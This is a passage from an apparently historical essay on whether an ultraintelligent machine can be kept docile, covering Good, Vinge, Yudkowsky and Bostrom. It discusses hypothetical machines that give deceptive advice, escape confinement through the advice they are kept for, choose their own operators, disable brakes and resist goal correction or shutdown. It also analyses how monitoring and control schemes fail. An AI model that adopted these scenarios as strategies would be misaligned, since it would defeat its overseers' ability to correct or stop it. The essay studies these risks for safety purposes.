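The condition applies to "the machine", by which Good meant the first ultraintelligent one. He did not say whether its successors must also be docile, but his conclusion that people would need to make no further inventions follows only if they are. After the explosion, the successors would be the most capable machines. If one of them was defiant, people would need to invent a way to control it, because the first machine's docility would not give them one.

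Advice about the first machine would probably not apply to later ones either. On the opening page of the paper, Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The first machine might advise people to weaken certain connections between its artificial neurons, but that advice would be useless for a later machine that had no neurons.

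Good's conclusion therefore holds only if people get reliable advice about every machine in the line, and he gave no reason to believe they would.

One way to fill the gap is to ask each machine, before it builds its successor, how to control that successor. As the designer, the machine should know more about its successor than anyone else, but Good's account of the first machine suggests that designers may know rather little. He thought its makers might not need a detailed knowledge of semantics, the study of meaning, because the neural network would largely take care of it. In 1962 he had proposed saying that a machine makes a "judgement" when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. If people can build a machine without understanding how it will reach its judgments, that machine may build its successor in the same way.

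Good also considered a machine that builds no successor. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He repeated his 1962 answer that the machine could improve itself instead, this time by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". Although this case involves only one machine, satisfying the docility condition once would not be enough, because what people learned from the machine at the start might describe equipment it had since replaced. They would have to ask again after every large change.

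### Advice from a machine that nobody yet controls

A more basic difficulty arises if people switch on the first machine and ask it how to keep it under control. Unless they already know how, they cannot be sure that the machine is telling the truth, so they seem able to trust its advice only when they do not need it.

This does not refute Good's sentence, which only says what would follow if the machine were docile. But anyone using the sentence as a plan would first have to find out whether the machine is docile, and the machine's advice on how to control it is poor evidence of that.

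Good's own theory of evidence shows how poor this evidence is. As a Bayesian, he started from an initial probability for a claim and revised it as evidence came in. Evidence can raise the probability only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose people are 90 per cent confident that the machine is docile. They ask it for advice, and it tells them to keep its power supply in a separate building and to compare its memory every week with an earlier copy. A docile machine would give advice that sounds this sensible 99 times in 100, say, and a deceptive one 95 times in 100, because it would know what sensible advice sounds like. The advice should therefore raise their confidence only to 90.4 per cent.

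They would learn more by testing the advice. A good reply to the objection is that a solution is often easier to check than to find. Good gave an example in 1962, though he used it to make a different point. A computer had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. For a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB, the proof compares the triangle with itself read backwards, BOA. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles must be equal. Good thought that some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of themselves. Yet anyone who knows the rule about congruent triangles can check this one in a minute, whether or not the computer is honest.

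If people could check advice on control even half as well, the circle would be much less troubling. Suppose sound advice passes their tests 95 per cent of the time and deceptive advice 20 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise their confidence that the machine is docile from 90 per cent to nearly 98 per cent.

But unlike a proof about triangles, which concerns fixed objects, advice on control concerns what a machine cleverer than the checkers will do in situations that have not yet arisen. If the machine says that a certain button will stop it, they can press the button today and watch it stop, but they learn much less about what will happen when the machine has a reason to disable the button. They would also find it hard to notice omissions. The machine might describe several real weaknesses in its restraints and leave out the one it could use.

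Checking also takes time and may come too late, as Wiener had warned. People could avoid this with the first machine by leaving it idle until they had finished checking. This would be harder once new designs came quickly, each with its own advice to check, and medicine made "giant strides every month", as Good expected.

People could also ask a weaker machine first. A machine only slightly cleverer than its makers might advise them on one slightly cleverer than itself. They could follow most of its reasoning, and it would be less able to deceive them than an ultraintelligent machine would. Plans to hand AI safety research to AI, which Conitzer criticises, rest on much the same hope. Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps be performed by people and machines working very closely together. Together they could check the first ultraintelligent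 machine's advice better than people could alone.

This reply depends on having intermediate machines to ask, and Good thought there would be few. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, they could fairly probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. If he was right, the stage at which a machine is clever enough to help but still weak enough to check may end as soon as somebody doubles the budget. In 1959 he had wanted a longer transition so that people could adapt, and it would also give them time to get this advice.

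A second machine could also help detect a lie. If two machines that have never been in contact give the same account of how to control them, they are less likely to be lying, although both might have the same reason to lie. Good's 1962 plan would have ruled out this check, because he wanted a single oracle and expected rival machines to merge.

These methods can strengthen trust in a machine only if people already have some reason to think that at least one of the machines is docile. To find that reason, they would have to return to the question Good left open in 1959, how to give a machine an aim.

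### Why Good wanted the machine anyway

Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He did not say there what threatened it. A little later he wrote that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that machines might solve the social problems they themselves caused as well as those that "microbes and men" had already created.

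Barrat names the threats as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. He also suggests a link with Good's own life. Good was Jewish, and his father had left Poland to escape pogroms. He had helped to defeat Germany using some of the earliest electronic computers, so he had seen machines help people through a mortal danger. This is a plausible guess about Good's motives, but it does not show that human survival depended on the machine. According to his former assistant, Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

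Good also tried to put a price on an ultraintelligent machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good reasoned that the machine would by definition be worth far more, and that it might not be extravagant to value it at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £10¹⁷. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He also saw possible ethical problems in how owners might treat even a successful machine, asking whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent one when it became obsolete.

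The remark about the sign matters more than the size of the number. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build the machine. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so if the machine were sure to be a blessing, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the money. Now suppose that a good machine is worth one megakeynes and a bad one costs the world the same amount. If *p* is the probability that the machine turns out well, its expected value in megakeynes is

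*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, however cheap the machine is. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.02 megakeynes, which is 20 million times the sum Good hoped to get for building the machine. On these assumptions, work on making the machine docile would be worth far more than its construction budget, but Good covers docility in half a sentence of his argument.

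Even if survival did depend on the machine, it would not follow that people should build it early. That would also depend on how much they could learn about control by waiting. Suppose that each year without the machine carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, and that a machine built now has a 60 per cent chance of being docile. Suppose also that a docile machine permanently ends the danger and any other kind causes extinction. If people wait ten years, they have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving to build the machine, so waiting is the better choice if it raises the chance of docility above roughly 66 per cent.

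### The missing half of the sentence

According to Barrat, people who quote Good's paragraph almost always leave out the opening line about survival and the second half of the "last invention" sentence. One online collection of Good's quotations puts a full stop after "make", where he had a comma. A course page at Roanoke College ends the sentence at the same place and cites Barrat's book, which also cuts it there but restores the rest a few paragraphs later. The page includes Barrat's comment that control of the machine "isn't a given", so it presents the worry as Barrat's rather than Good's. However, an extract from a later book on the reading site Bookmate keeps the second half of the sentence.

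Good seems to have seen no problem of control if the condition is left out, and he can seem to be warning people against building the machine if a quotation omits his opening line. Virginia Tech, where he later taught, uses the introduction as the abstract in its record of a reprint of his paper. Someone who reads only that record learns that human survival depends on the machine, but not that the machine has to be docile.

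Good himself was the first to drop the condition that the machine be docile. He did so in the paper's conclusions, where he restated his conditional claim as a forecast. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be "the last invention that man need make", since it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

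Good may have thought that one mention of the condition was enough. But if the condition still applied, his forecast that people would more probably than not build the machine and need no further inventions implied that the machine, once built, was more likely than not to be docile. He gave no argument for that, either when he stated the condition or when he left it out. Anyone who quotes his conclusions without his argument, even in full, can therefore omit the condition.

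## Doubts that a superior machine would stay docile, 1966 to 1998

Like Good himself, the novelist Arthur C. Clarke dropped the condition that the machine be docile. In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), he quoted Good as writing that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, and left out the rest of the sentence. But Clarke did not assume that the machine would be docile. He also quoted Good's remark that building it would be "playing with fire", and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be in the position of those animals.

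Clarke then turned to Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Minsky left open whether people could keep some control of them, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called that phrase ominous, but in his own forecast he was fairly content to give up control. He imagined ultraintelligent machines going their own way in the deep sea or in space, while people lived beside them much as the Amish live beside the rest of America. He expected this arrangement to be stable for centuries, but the Amish do not govern the United States and can farm in peace only as long as the majority lets them.

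### Who holds the switch

In 1970 Good still expected the machine within a few decades. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with its dangers. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject by lukeprog (2012), quotes his reasons. He wrote that even a small chance of the machine coming soon deserved attention, because the effects would be enormous, "good or bad". He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

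Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power, but Good described how this could fail. In his scenario, the machine recommends its own operators and suggests paying them well. It chooses older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

The switch works throughout this story. The machine doesn't disobey anyone in the early steps, because people make the appointments themselves after hearing its advice. Wiener had feared that people would understand the danger too late to act. Here some people might understand it in time, but they no longer work in the building. Good's 1965 argument relied on the machine's advice to keep people in control, but in this story people lose control by following that advice.

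The story assumes that the machine wants to stay on. That is plausible if it has a long task that it can't finish while it is off. But a machine that did not care about being switched off would have no reason to choose its operators so carefully.

Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", if possible, as they should with politicians. This is closer to his 1959 remark about an aim of service than to the docility condition. The comparison with politicians offers limited reassurance. Voters often misjudge a politician's motives, but they can compare his promises with his record and remove him at the next election. People lose the power of removal if a machine chooses its own operators, and a machine far cleverer than its observers might keep a spotless record for as long as it needed one.

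Good also asked how bad a takeover would be. If people died out and the machines were not conscious, a complex society would continue with nobody to take an interest in it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero. He gave a negative value to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, so he preferred the zombie world to those. By this measure, people have no special right to be in charge, and human command is worth having only if people use it to live well.

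### Ethics instead of obedience?

In his 1982 paper *Ethical Machines*, Good asked how to design a machine that behaves ethically. This seems to move away from obedience, since an ethical machine would refuse a wicked order. But he saw that the designers would first need to know what ethics requires, and after 2,500 years philosophers were "nowhere near" solving their problems. In the passage lukeprog quotes, he suggested one approach that could not be ruled out, which was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems.

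In 1965 Good had wanted the machine to supply a method of control that its makers lacked, and now he wanted it to supply a theory of right and wrong. People would again have to trust the machine before they had made it trustworthy. Its answer would also be harder to check than advice about a stop button, because nobody has a test for a theory of ethics, and one that surprised everyone might be either a discovery or a trick.

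The plan is not quite circular, because the first machine would have to be honest but not yet good. It could work on ethics as it might work on geometry, without any concern for people. Its makers would then have a correct theory, but they would still have to build a machine that acted on it, since knowing what is right does not guarantee wanting to do it. In the meantime they would need to keep the first machine under control, so the plan only postpones the need for obedience.

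In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) credited Good with another ethical idea, a "Meta-Golden Rule". Vinge paraphrased it as the rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He found it wonderful but said most of his friends did not believe it, because the benefit to those who follow it is hard to state.

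Suppose machine A, in a line of self-improving machines, is about to build a cleverer machine, B, and wants B to treat it well. Treating people well would not achieve this, because A's kindness to people does not make B kind to A. A could instead build B to follow a general rule of kindness, which would protect people too. But A could protect itself equally well by building B to be kind to A alone, so people are protected only if A already cares about them.

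### Decisions that people should keep

In his essay, Clarke mentions Doctor, a program that conducted psychiatric interviews. He reported that 60 per cent of the patients would not believe afterwards that they had been talking to a machine, and joked that this only showed how little intelligence most conversation needs. Doctor was a version of ELIZA, by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and it worked largely by turning people's own statements back into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in a program that understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. Wilks is impatient with philosophers who declare AI dangerous without examining its methods, but he allows that Weizenbaum at least built his program before warning about it.

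In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers some tasks, such as the work of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if computers can do them. He distinguished calculation, which a machine can carry out, from judgment, which draws on having lived a human life. He also worried that when officials act on the output of a system nobody fully understands, each can blame the system and no one answers for the decision.

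Weizenbaum's objection differs from the fear of losing control. Suppose engineers build a sentencing machine that is never biased, always explains itself and stops the moment anyone tells it to. Someone who feared only a loss of control would accept it, but Weizenbaum would still object, because it would send a person to prison whom no human being had judged. His examples give less reason to object to a machine that designs computer chips and, step by step, its own successor, though people might lose control there first. His argument applies more directly to deciding what the successor is for and what counts as a better one, since those decisions call for judgment.

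The objection does not depend on what machines can do, so no improvement in them can refute it. But if the machine convicted fewer innocent people than human judges do, keeping the human judges would mean sending more innocent people to prison for the sake of a principle. A court could try to avoid this by letting a judge take the machine's advice and sign the sentence, but a judge who always signed would be only formally responsible for the decision.

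Weizenbaum also went further than the later Asilomar principle on delegation, which lets people choose what they hand over to machines. He thought some of those choices would be wrong even if people made them freely.

### Nobody's tool

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in March 1993. He predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. Progress would then become a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Unlike Clarke, he quoted Good's sentence with the docility condition, but he argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

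This is an argument against the possibility of command, and it would apply even if there were only one laboratory in the world. It is weak because rabbits had no part in making people. If rabbits had been able to choose what people want, people might now spend their days growing food for them. Intelligence also doesn't settle who serves whom, since parents get up at night for a baby who is far less intelligent than they are. The baby doesn't strictly command them, because they decide when to ignore him. So the comparison with animals makes it doubtful that a much less intelligent species could give orders and enforce them, but it doesn't show that the machine's aims would differ from ours.

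The engineer Eric Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming, and proposed confining them so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and argued against it. He asked the reader to imagine being confined at home, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

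At that ratio, a master who spends an hour reading a message gives the prisoner about 114 years to prepare the next one. But the prisoner also needs to learn which advice would work on his masters, and if they answer once a day, the 365 replies he gets in a year of their time may not teach him enough. They can also restrict what he sends. If they accept only mathematical proofs and check them line by line, it is hard to see how a proof would free him.

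*Technological Singularity* by Vinge (1993), a shorter magazine version of the essay, says only that the prisoner would find "a way to escape". It leaves out the most interesting part of the argument, which is that he escapes through the advice his masters keep him for. If they never act on it, he is harmless but useless, and the more kinds of advice they follow, the more chances he has. Confinement is therefore possible for a machine with a very narrow job, but Vinge's argument is strong against confining one that advises a government on everything.

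Vinge's prisoner, a human-like mind that merely runs faster, is also easier to guard against than other superhuman machines might be. He called such a mind "weakly superhuman" and suspected that the more worrying machines would think in a different way. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight, even if it ran at great speed for a thousand years. If a machine surpasses us as far as we surpass dogs, people may not be able to tell which of its advice is dangerous, however long they examine it.

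### What rules would cost

Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Asimov's laws, on different grounds. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. On this view, effective rules are possible, but Vinge denied that people would keep using them while their rivals did not.

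Self-improvement makes the argument stronger than Vinge's short statement of it. Suppose that machines without rules become 10 per cent more capable in each round of improvement, and machines with rules 8 per cent. After ten rounds the machines without rules are ahead by about 20 per cent, and after fifty rounds they are two and a half times as capable. A company or an army might accept a small, fixed handicap, but it would find a growing one much harder to accept.

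However, rules do not always reduce the kind of ability that owners want. A driver can go faster in a car with good brakes. An owner has little use for a brilliant machine that ignores him, so he would pay for some obedience even if he cared about nobody else. Competition works against the rules that protect other people, or that prevent harm he expects to happen only after he has sold the machine. The pressure also depends on the type of competition, since a rule against harming people is a serious handicap in a war but a fairly small one in a hospital. The same applies to Weizenbaum's limits. Courts do not compete with one another as armies do, so a country could probably keep its human judges long after it had felt forced to give up its human generals.

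A writer named Cade had already raised the problem of competition in 1966, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. Cade imagined a nation that builds a superhuman machine to advise on policy. If the nation restricts the machine's information, the advice gets worse. If it does not, it has "virtually" surrendered control to the machine's judgment. A nation that did surrender control would soon dominate the world, so some nation would eventually try it, and the others would have to choose between government by their own machines and foreign rule. In this scenario, each government gives up command deliberately because keeping it would put the nation at a disadvantage, and this can happen even if the machine never disobeys.

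Vinge concluded that laws could not prevent superhuman machines. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it, he wrote, work would continue, because a country that forbade the machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first. This is true of a law that binds one country, but less clearly true of an agreement that binds them all, since there would be no "someone else", provided that each country could check on the others. And if every government believed that the machine would destroy its own country too, none would gain by building it, just as in Conitzer's game when the damage is high enough.

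Vinge's best reply is that it takes only one builder. Suppose twenty governments could each build the machine, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one government goes ahead is about 64 per cent. So competition can defeat human command even when almost everyone judges the danger correctly. But this is a reason for inspections and penalties, and it doesn't show that they must fail. Vinge did not examine how they might work.

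In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a different reason for going ahead. He wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that we have "very little choice", because a virus or an asteroid will one day destroy any culture that is not capable enough to deal with it. He also noted that larger disasters are rarer. A disaster that may not come for a million years is a poor reason to build the machine before anyone knows how to control it.

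### Amplified people

Vinge did not believe that people could prevent or confine superhuman intelligence, so he looked for a way to influence how it begins. He wrote that people could at least "establish initial conditions", as even a large avalanche starts with something small. He put some hope in intelligence amplification, using computers to make people cleverer instead of building a separate mind. He thought this might well be easier, because nobody would first have to work out what a mind is. He proposed that people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams, and he wanted decision-support programs that users guide as much as the programs inform them.

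This would change the question of command, because there would be no separate machine to obey or rebel. But the human can become the slow part of the team. If the computer improves every year and the person does not, a rival team will eventually do better by consulting its person less. Competition will then favour teams with little human involvement, just as it favours machines without rules.

Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer route, but was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might provide more options. He feared that amplifying human intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". The danger in that case is that the few people in command would have far too much power over everyone else. Because people evolved to treat competition as deadly, he thought that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one.

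Even in the best outcome Vinge could imagine, humans would keep little command. People would become their own successors, and those who stayed as they were could hope for kind treatment, perhaps including "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Wiener's Roman always took the Greek's advice, but he at least made the final decision himself. Vinge also doubted that people who went on improving themselves would remain the same people. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind could have with its former self once it had grown great enough and looked back. Just as engineers who approve machine A know little about machine J, a person who approves of himself today may know little about what he will want after nine rounds of amplification.

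### Survival or extinction

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. According to Barrat, nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who published part of it. Good's 1965 paper had opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he added that "we are lemmings".

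The evidence for this change of mind is second-hand, consisting of Barrat's extract from the note and Pendleton's recollection that Good had changed his view. The New Statesman (2023) quotes nearly the same lines, but it may have taken them from Barrat's book, which had been out for years. There is no strong reason to doubt the quotation, but it is a few playful sentences in an award biography, and "suspects" is a cautious word coming from a statistician who spent his life attaching degrees of belief to claims.

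The reason Good gave there is competition. He did not write that a docile machine is impossible, or explain how competition leads to a takeover. Rival countries might build the machine before they know how to control it, or leave out safeguards that slow it down, as Vinge expected. Or they might hand it one decision after another, as Cade expected, and then even a perfectly docile machine could end up in charge.

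If competition is the cause, the obvious remedy is an agreement between states. In 1962 Good wanted a single oracle under the United Nations, and in 1970 he still discussed a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. By 1998 he apparently no longer expected any such arrangement to come in time.

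## Friendly AI: the right goals instead of obedience, 2000 to 2009

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, wanted to build a superior machine that would not need to be held in check. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design at nearly book length. By "Friendly AI" he meant a system that benefits people, does not harm them, and stays that way however far it improves itself. In 1959, Good had wanted to give machines the aim of serving people, but he had not explained how to do so or why the aim would last.

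### Why Yudkowsky did not want an obedient machine

One reason was engineering caution. Yudkowsky wrote that the designer of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The designer of a self-improving machine should likewise assume that it may understand all of its own code, succeed in hiding its thoughts, and become superintelligent within weeks or hours, in what he called a "hard takeoff". A safeguard that works only while the machine is weak or misinformed would then fail when people most needed it.

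Yudkowsky also thought orders were the wrong tool. In old stories, a devil twists the words of a wish, or a golem told to polish the dishes polishes them until they are as thin as paper. But a woman who decides to cross the street does not worry that she will pave it over by mistake, because she has her own purpose behind the words. Yudkowsky wanted to give the machine whatever produces people's wishes, so that it would arrive at the same wishes without an order.

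A machine that rewrites its own code will also come across any restraint its makers have added. If the restraint serves none of the machine's goals, it looks like a fault to repair. Yudkowsky therefore wanted only features that the machine would put back if someone deleted them. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", he wrote. ("Wanting" need not involve any feeling here. It means that the system chooses its actions to bring something about.)

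This also answers Wiener's comparison with a clever slave. Yudkowsky argued that people resent their masters because their ancestors competed for status in tribes, and that a designed mind would not acquire such emotions by accident. He wrote that anyone who starts to think of "controlling" the AI should lose their programmer's licence. He still wanted safeguards, since radiation might flip a bit in the machine's memory and corrupt its goals. But a Friendly machine would not want that either, so it should help build the safeguards.

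### How a goal can survive a rewrite

Yudkowsky's design has one top goal, Friendliness, and everything else is a means to it. Self-improvement is desirable only because the system predicts that a more capable Friendly system will do more good.

Suppose such a system is considering a change to its code. It predicts what it would do after the change and scores the result by its present goal. If *U* measures how well the world meets that goal, the system accepts the change only if

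expected *U* with the change > expected *U* without it.

A change that makes it better at curing patients passes this test, but one that makes it indifferent to them fails, because the present system still aims to cure them and can foresee that the changed one would not. The system would therefore reject that change without anyone having to forbid it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the point with Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people killed and knows what the pill would do.

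Yudkowsky and his colleagues acknowledge that the system has to predict correctly, and write that it may need to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophe. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. A 99 per cent chance would require a risk of about one in a hundred million per change. They hoped for such reliability because a computer chip runs code almost perfectly predictably. For example, an inspector might establish that the chess computer Deep Blue searches for winning positions, even if she cannot tell whether it will beat Garry Kasparov.

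But even perfect prediction does not guarantee that the goal survives, because the test protects only the expected value of *U*, and a rewrite that might remove the goal can still raise that value. Suppose a machine cures 1,000 patients a year. A rewrite has a 90 per cent chance of raising this by half and a 10 per cent chance of removing the goal, so that the machine cures nobody. The expected number of cures is 1,350, so the rewrite passes the test. After ten such rewrites the expected number is about 20,000, but in roughly two cases out of three the machine has lost the goal. People who do not want to take that gamble need a machine that is more cautious than the test requires.

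### When the first goals are wrong

The same test protects a bad goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. If its programmers had changed their minds in 1850 and offered it better values, it would have refused them because it would have predicted that they would lead to less slavery.

*Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of Yudkowsky's work, explains that if a machine's goals are "correct by definition", any change to them automatically conflicts with them. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the machine treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and what the programmers say as evidence.

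He worked through the arithmetic for a simpler belief, that curiosity leads to discoveries. The machine initially gives this a probability of 10 per cent, so it is true in 10,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. The programmers say it is true in 9,000 of those worlds, and wrongly say so in only 9 of the 90,000 where it is false. The belief is therefore true in 9,000 of the 9,009 worlds where they say it is, so hearing them say it raises the machine's confidence to 99.9 per cent. A statement about Friendliness could revise a goal in the same way. The machine would have a reason to accept the correction, because it would bring the machine closer to what it was aiming at.

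This result depends on the machine expecting the programmers to make the false statement in only 9 of those 90,000 worlds. If it expected the statement in 9,000 of them, hearing it would raise the machine's confidence only to 50 per cent. The machine's trust in the programmers also comes partly from the programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that this was an unfortunate circularity, but replied that the machine can test how reliable they are.

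More seriously, this kind of evidence runs out. Yudkowsky described a "Bayesian Boundary", beyond which the machine understands people so well that it can anticipate everything they might tell it, so their words give it no new information. He expected a Friendly machine to follow the instructions they *would* have given for valid reasons, but the machine would judge which reasons were valid. People can therefore correct a machine this way only while they know something about Friendliness that it has not yet worked out.

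The programmers also have to install this openness to correction early. Yudkowsky wrote that it becomes necessary once the machine can resist changes to its goals and realise that such changes would keep it from achieving its current ones. A machine that already treats its goals as beyond question has no reason to start doubting them. The Institute therefore advised commercial developers to build each structural feature one step before they needed it.

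The proposal makes the first task easier, because people only have to give the machine a correct way of learning values, rather than the correct values themselves. But that method has to be right from the start, and nobody knew how to build it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky later described realising that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready".

### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky saw that a machine might become able to improve itself explosively before its goals were ready, because that ability depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting code, not on how much its programmers have taught it about Friendliness. In that case, he wrote, people should ask it to "hold off on a hard takeoff while the Friendship programmers catch up", a temporary delay he called a "controlled ascent".

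The simplest version is a counter. A primitive self-improving program might make about 1,000 improvements on an average day, such as finding a new rule of thumb or adjusting a setting. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter alerts the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down. Yudkowsky insisted that the counter should check the total after every improvement, because the program could make many improvements in an hour. For example, if the rate starts at 1,000 a day and doubles every hour, the total passes 50,000 after just under ten hours and would reach 100,000 an hour later.

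In a more general version, the program may make up to 50,000 unapproved improvements. The programmers press a switch to approve everything up to half an hour ago, and the count then includes only later improvements. At 50,000, the program stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

Once a machine can read all its own code, it will notice the brake and may remove it. Yudkowsky wrote, "Beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative", so the machine needs a reason to slow down that follows from its own goal. He proposed the reason that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may make the machine unfriendly. In his example, the value the machine places on a further improvement falls from +1,000 to −100 at the first limit and to −10,000 at the second. The machine keeps its earlier improvements but no longer has a reason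 to add to them.

Wiener had worried that machines would act before people could understand what they were doing. A controlled ascent makes the machine wait until people understand, although it doesn't help them understand any faster. It also governs the process of improvement, whereas a rule of good behaviour might cover only the present machine. Yudkowsky recommended the counter for every recursively self-improving system, however primitive. He was disturbed that nobody seemed to have seen any risk in Douglas Lenat's earlier program Eurisko, which could improve its own rules of thumb. He wrote that its only safeguard was that a hard takeoff was impossible.

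The brake has weaknesses, some of which he pointed out. A counter measures the number of improvements but not their size, so it would miss a machine that became generally intelligent within the first 50,000. The approval switch records only that somebody pressed it, not that anyone looked at the changes.

The programmers also have no veto. They may ask the machine for time, but it decides whether they still have a good reason. Yudkowsky thought they probably could not justify a permanent delay to it, or a series of short delays that it attributed to "loss of nerve". This may not matter much if the machine is as Friendly as the programmers hope, but they are asking for time because they are not yet sure that it is.

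Yudkowsky did not want human command in the long run. He saw no good reason why a Friendly machine should not become superintelligent as fast as it could and acquire as much physical power as possible, provided that power corrupts only humans. In one possible outcome, the machine would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer, and nobody could harm or alter another person without permission. People would control their own lives but no longer govern the machine. Someone who values human command because people are entitled to decide their own affairs might accept this, unless those affairs include how the world is run.

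### If the first superintelligence decides the rest

In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the motivation the first superintelligence received from its makers could decide the whole future. He argued that it would be very powerful, because it would plan better than people and invent new technologies. It might also have no rival, and it could prevent others from building one or interfering with its plans. Nor would it have any reason to abandon its top goal, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who will hurt you.

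In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also described a subtler failure, in which the machine creates a world that people now think they want but that lacks something essential to a good life. Wiener had also worried about mistaken wishes, but the harm in his example was limited to a bottle factory's owner losing his business.

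The argument depends on how far the first machine gets ahead. Suppose two projects are three months apart. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two years, the leader is only about 9 per cent more capable and could hardly dictate to everyone else. In that case, several machines with different goals would shape the future.

Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the importance of coming first with the first molecule that could copy itself, which was a poor replicator but matters in the history of life because it was first. However, its descendants changed beyond recognition. Coming first gives a machine's *goals* lasting influence only if they survive each rewrite, so Bostrom needs something like Yudkowsky's mechanism as well as a long lead.

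Bostrom wanted the top goal to be philanthropic and to give everyone a significant share of the benefits. He recognised that a machine's makers might build it to serve only a small group, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought this likely. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Institute's recommendations used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard, so the machine's builders could define them to suit themselves. He expected corporations to build machines to pursue profit, and governments to build them to pursue political and military power.

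Yudkowsky had written, in a passage Hibbard quotes, that he would expect any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He also wrote that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem. Hibbard answered that researchers do not choose the goals of a machine that costs billions of dollars, because they work for the organisation that owns it. He wanted a public movement to press for regulation and an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules.

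Hibbard was right that clever researchers don't guarantee well-chosen goals. A researcher may know how to make a machine benevolent while her employer pays her to make it profitable. But an agency can't enforce a standard of Friendliness that nobody has defined, so his demand for rigorous definitions applies to regulators as much as to programmers. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) granted that the Institute's later theory no longer relied on those undefined words, but complained that it still ignored politics.

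### Why a chess robot would guard its switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves, protecting their goals and acquiring resources. His argument weakened the reassurance Samuel had taken from the idea that a machine's intentions all derive from its programmer's.

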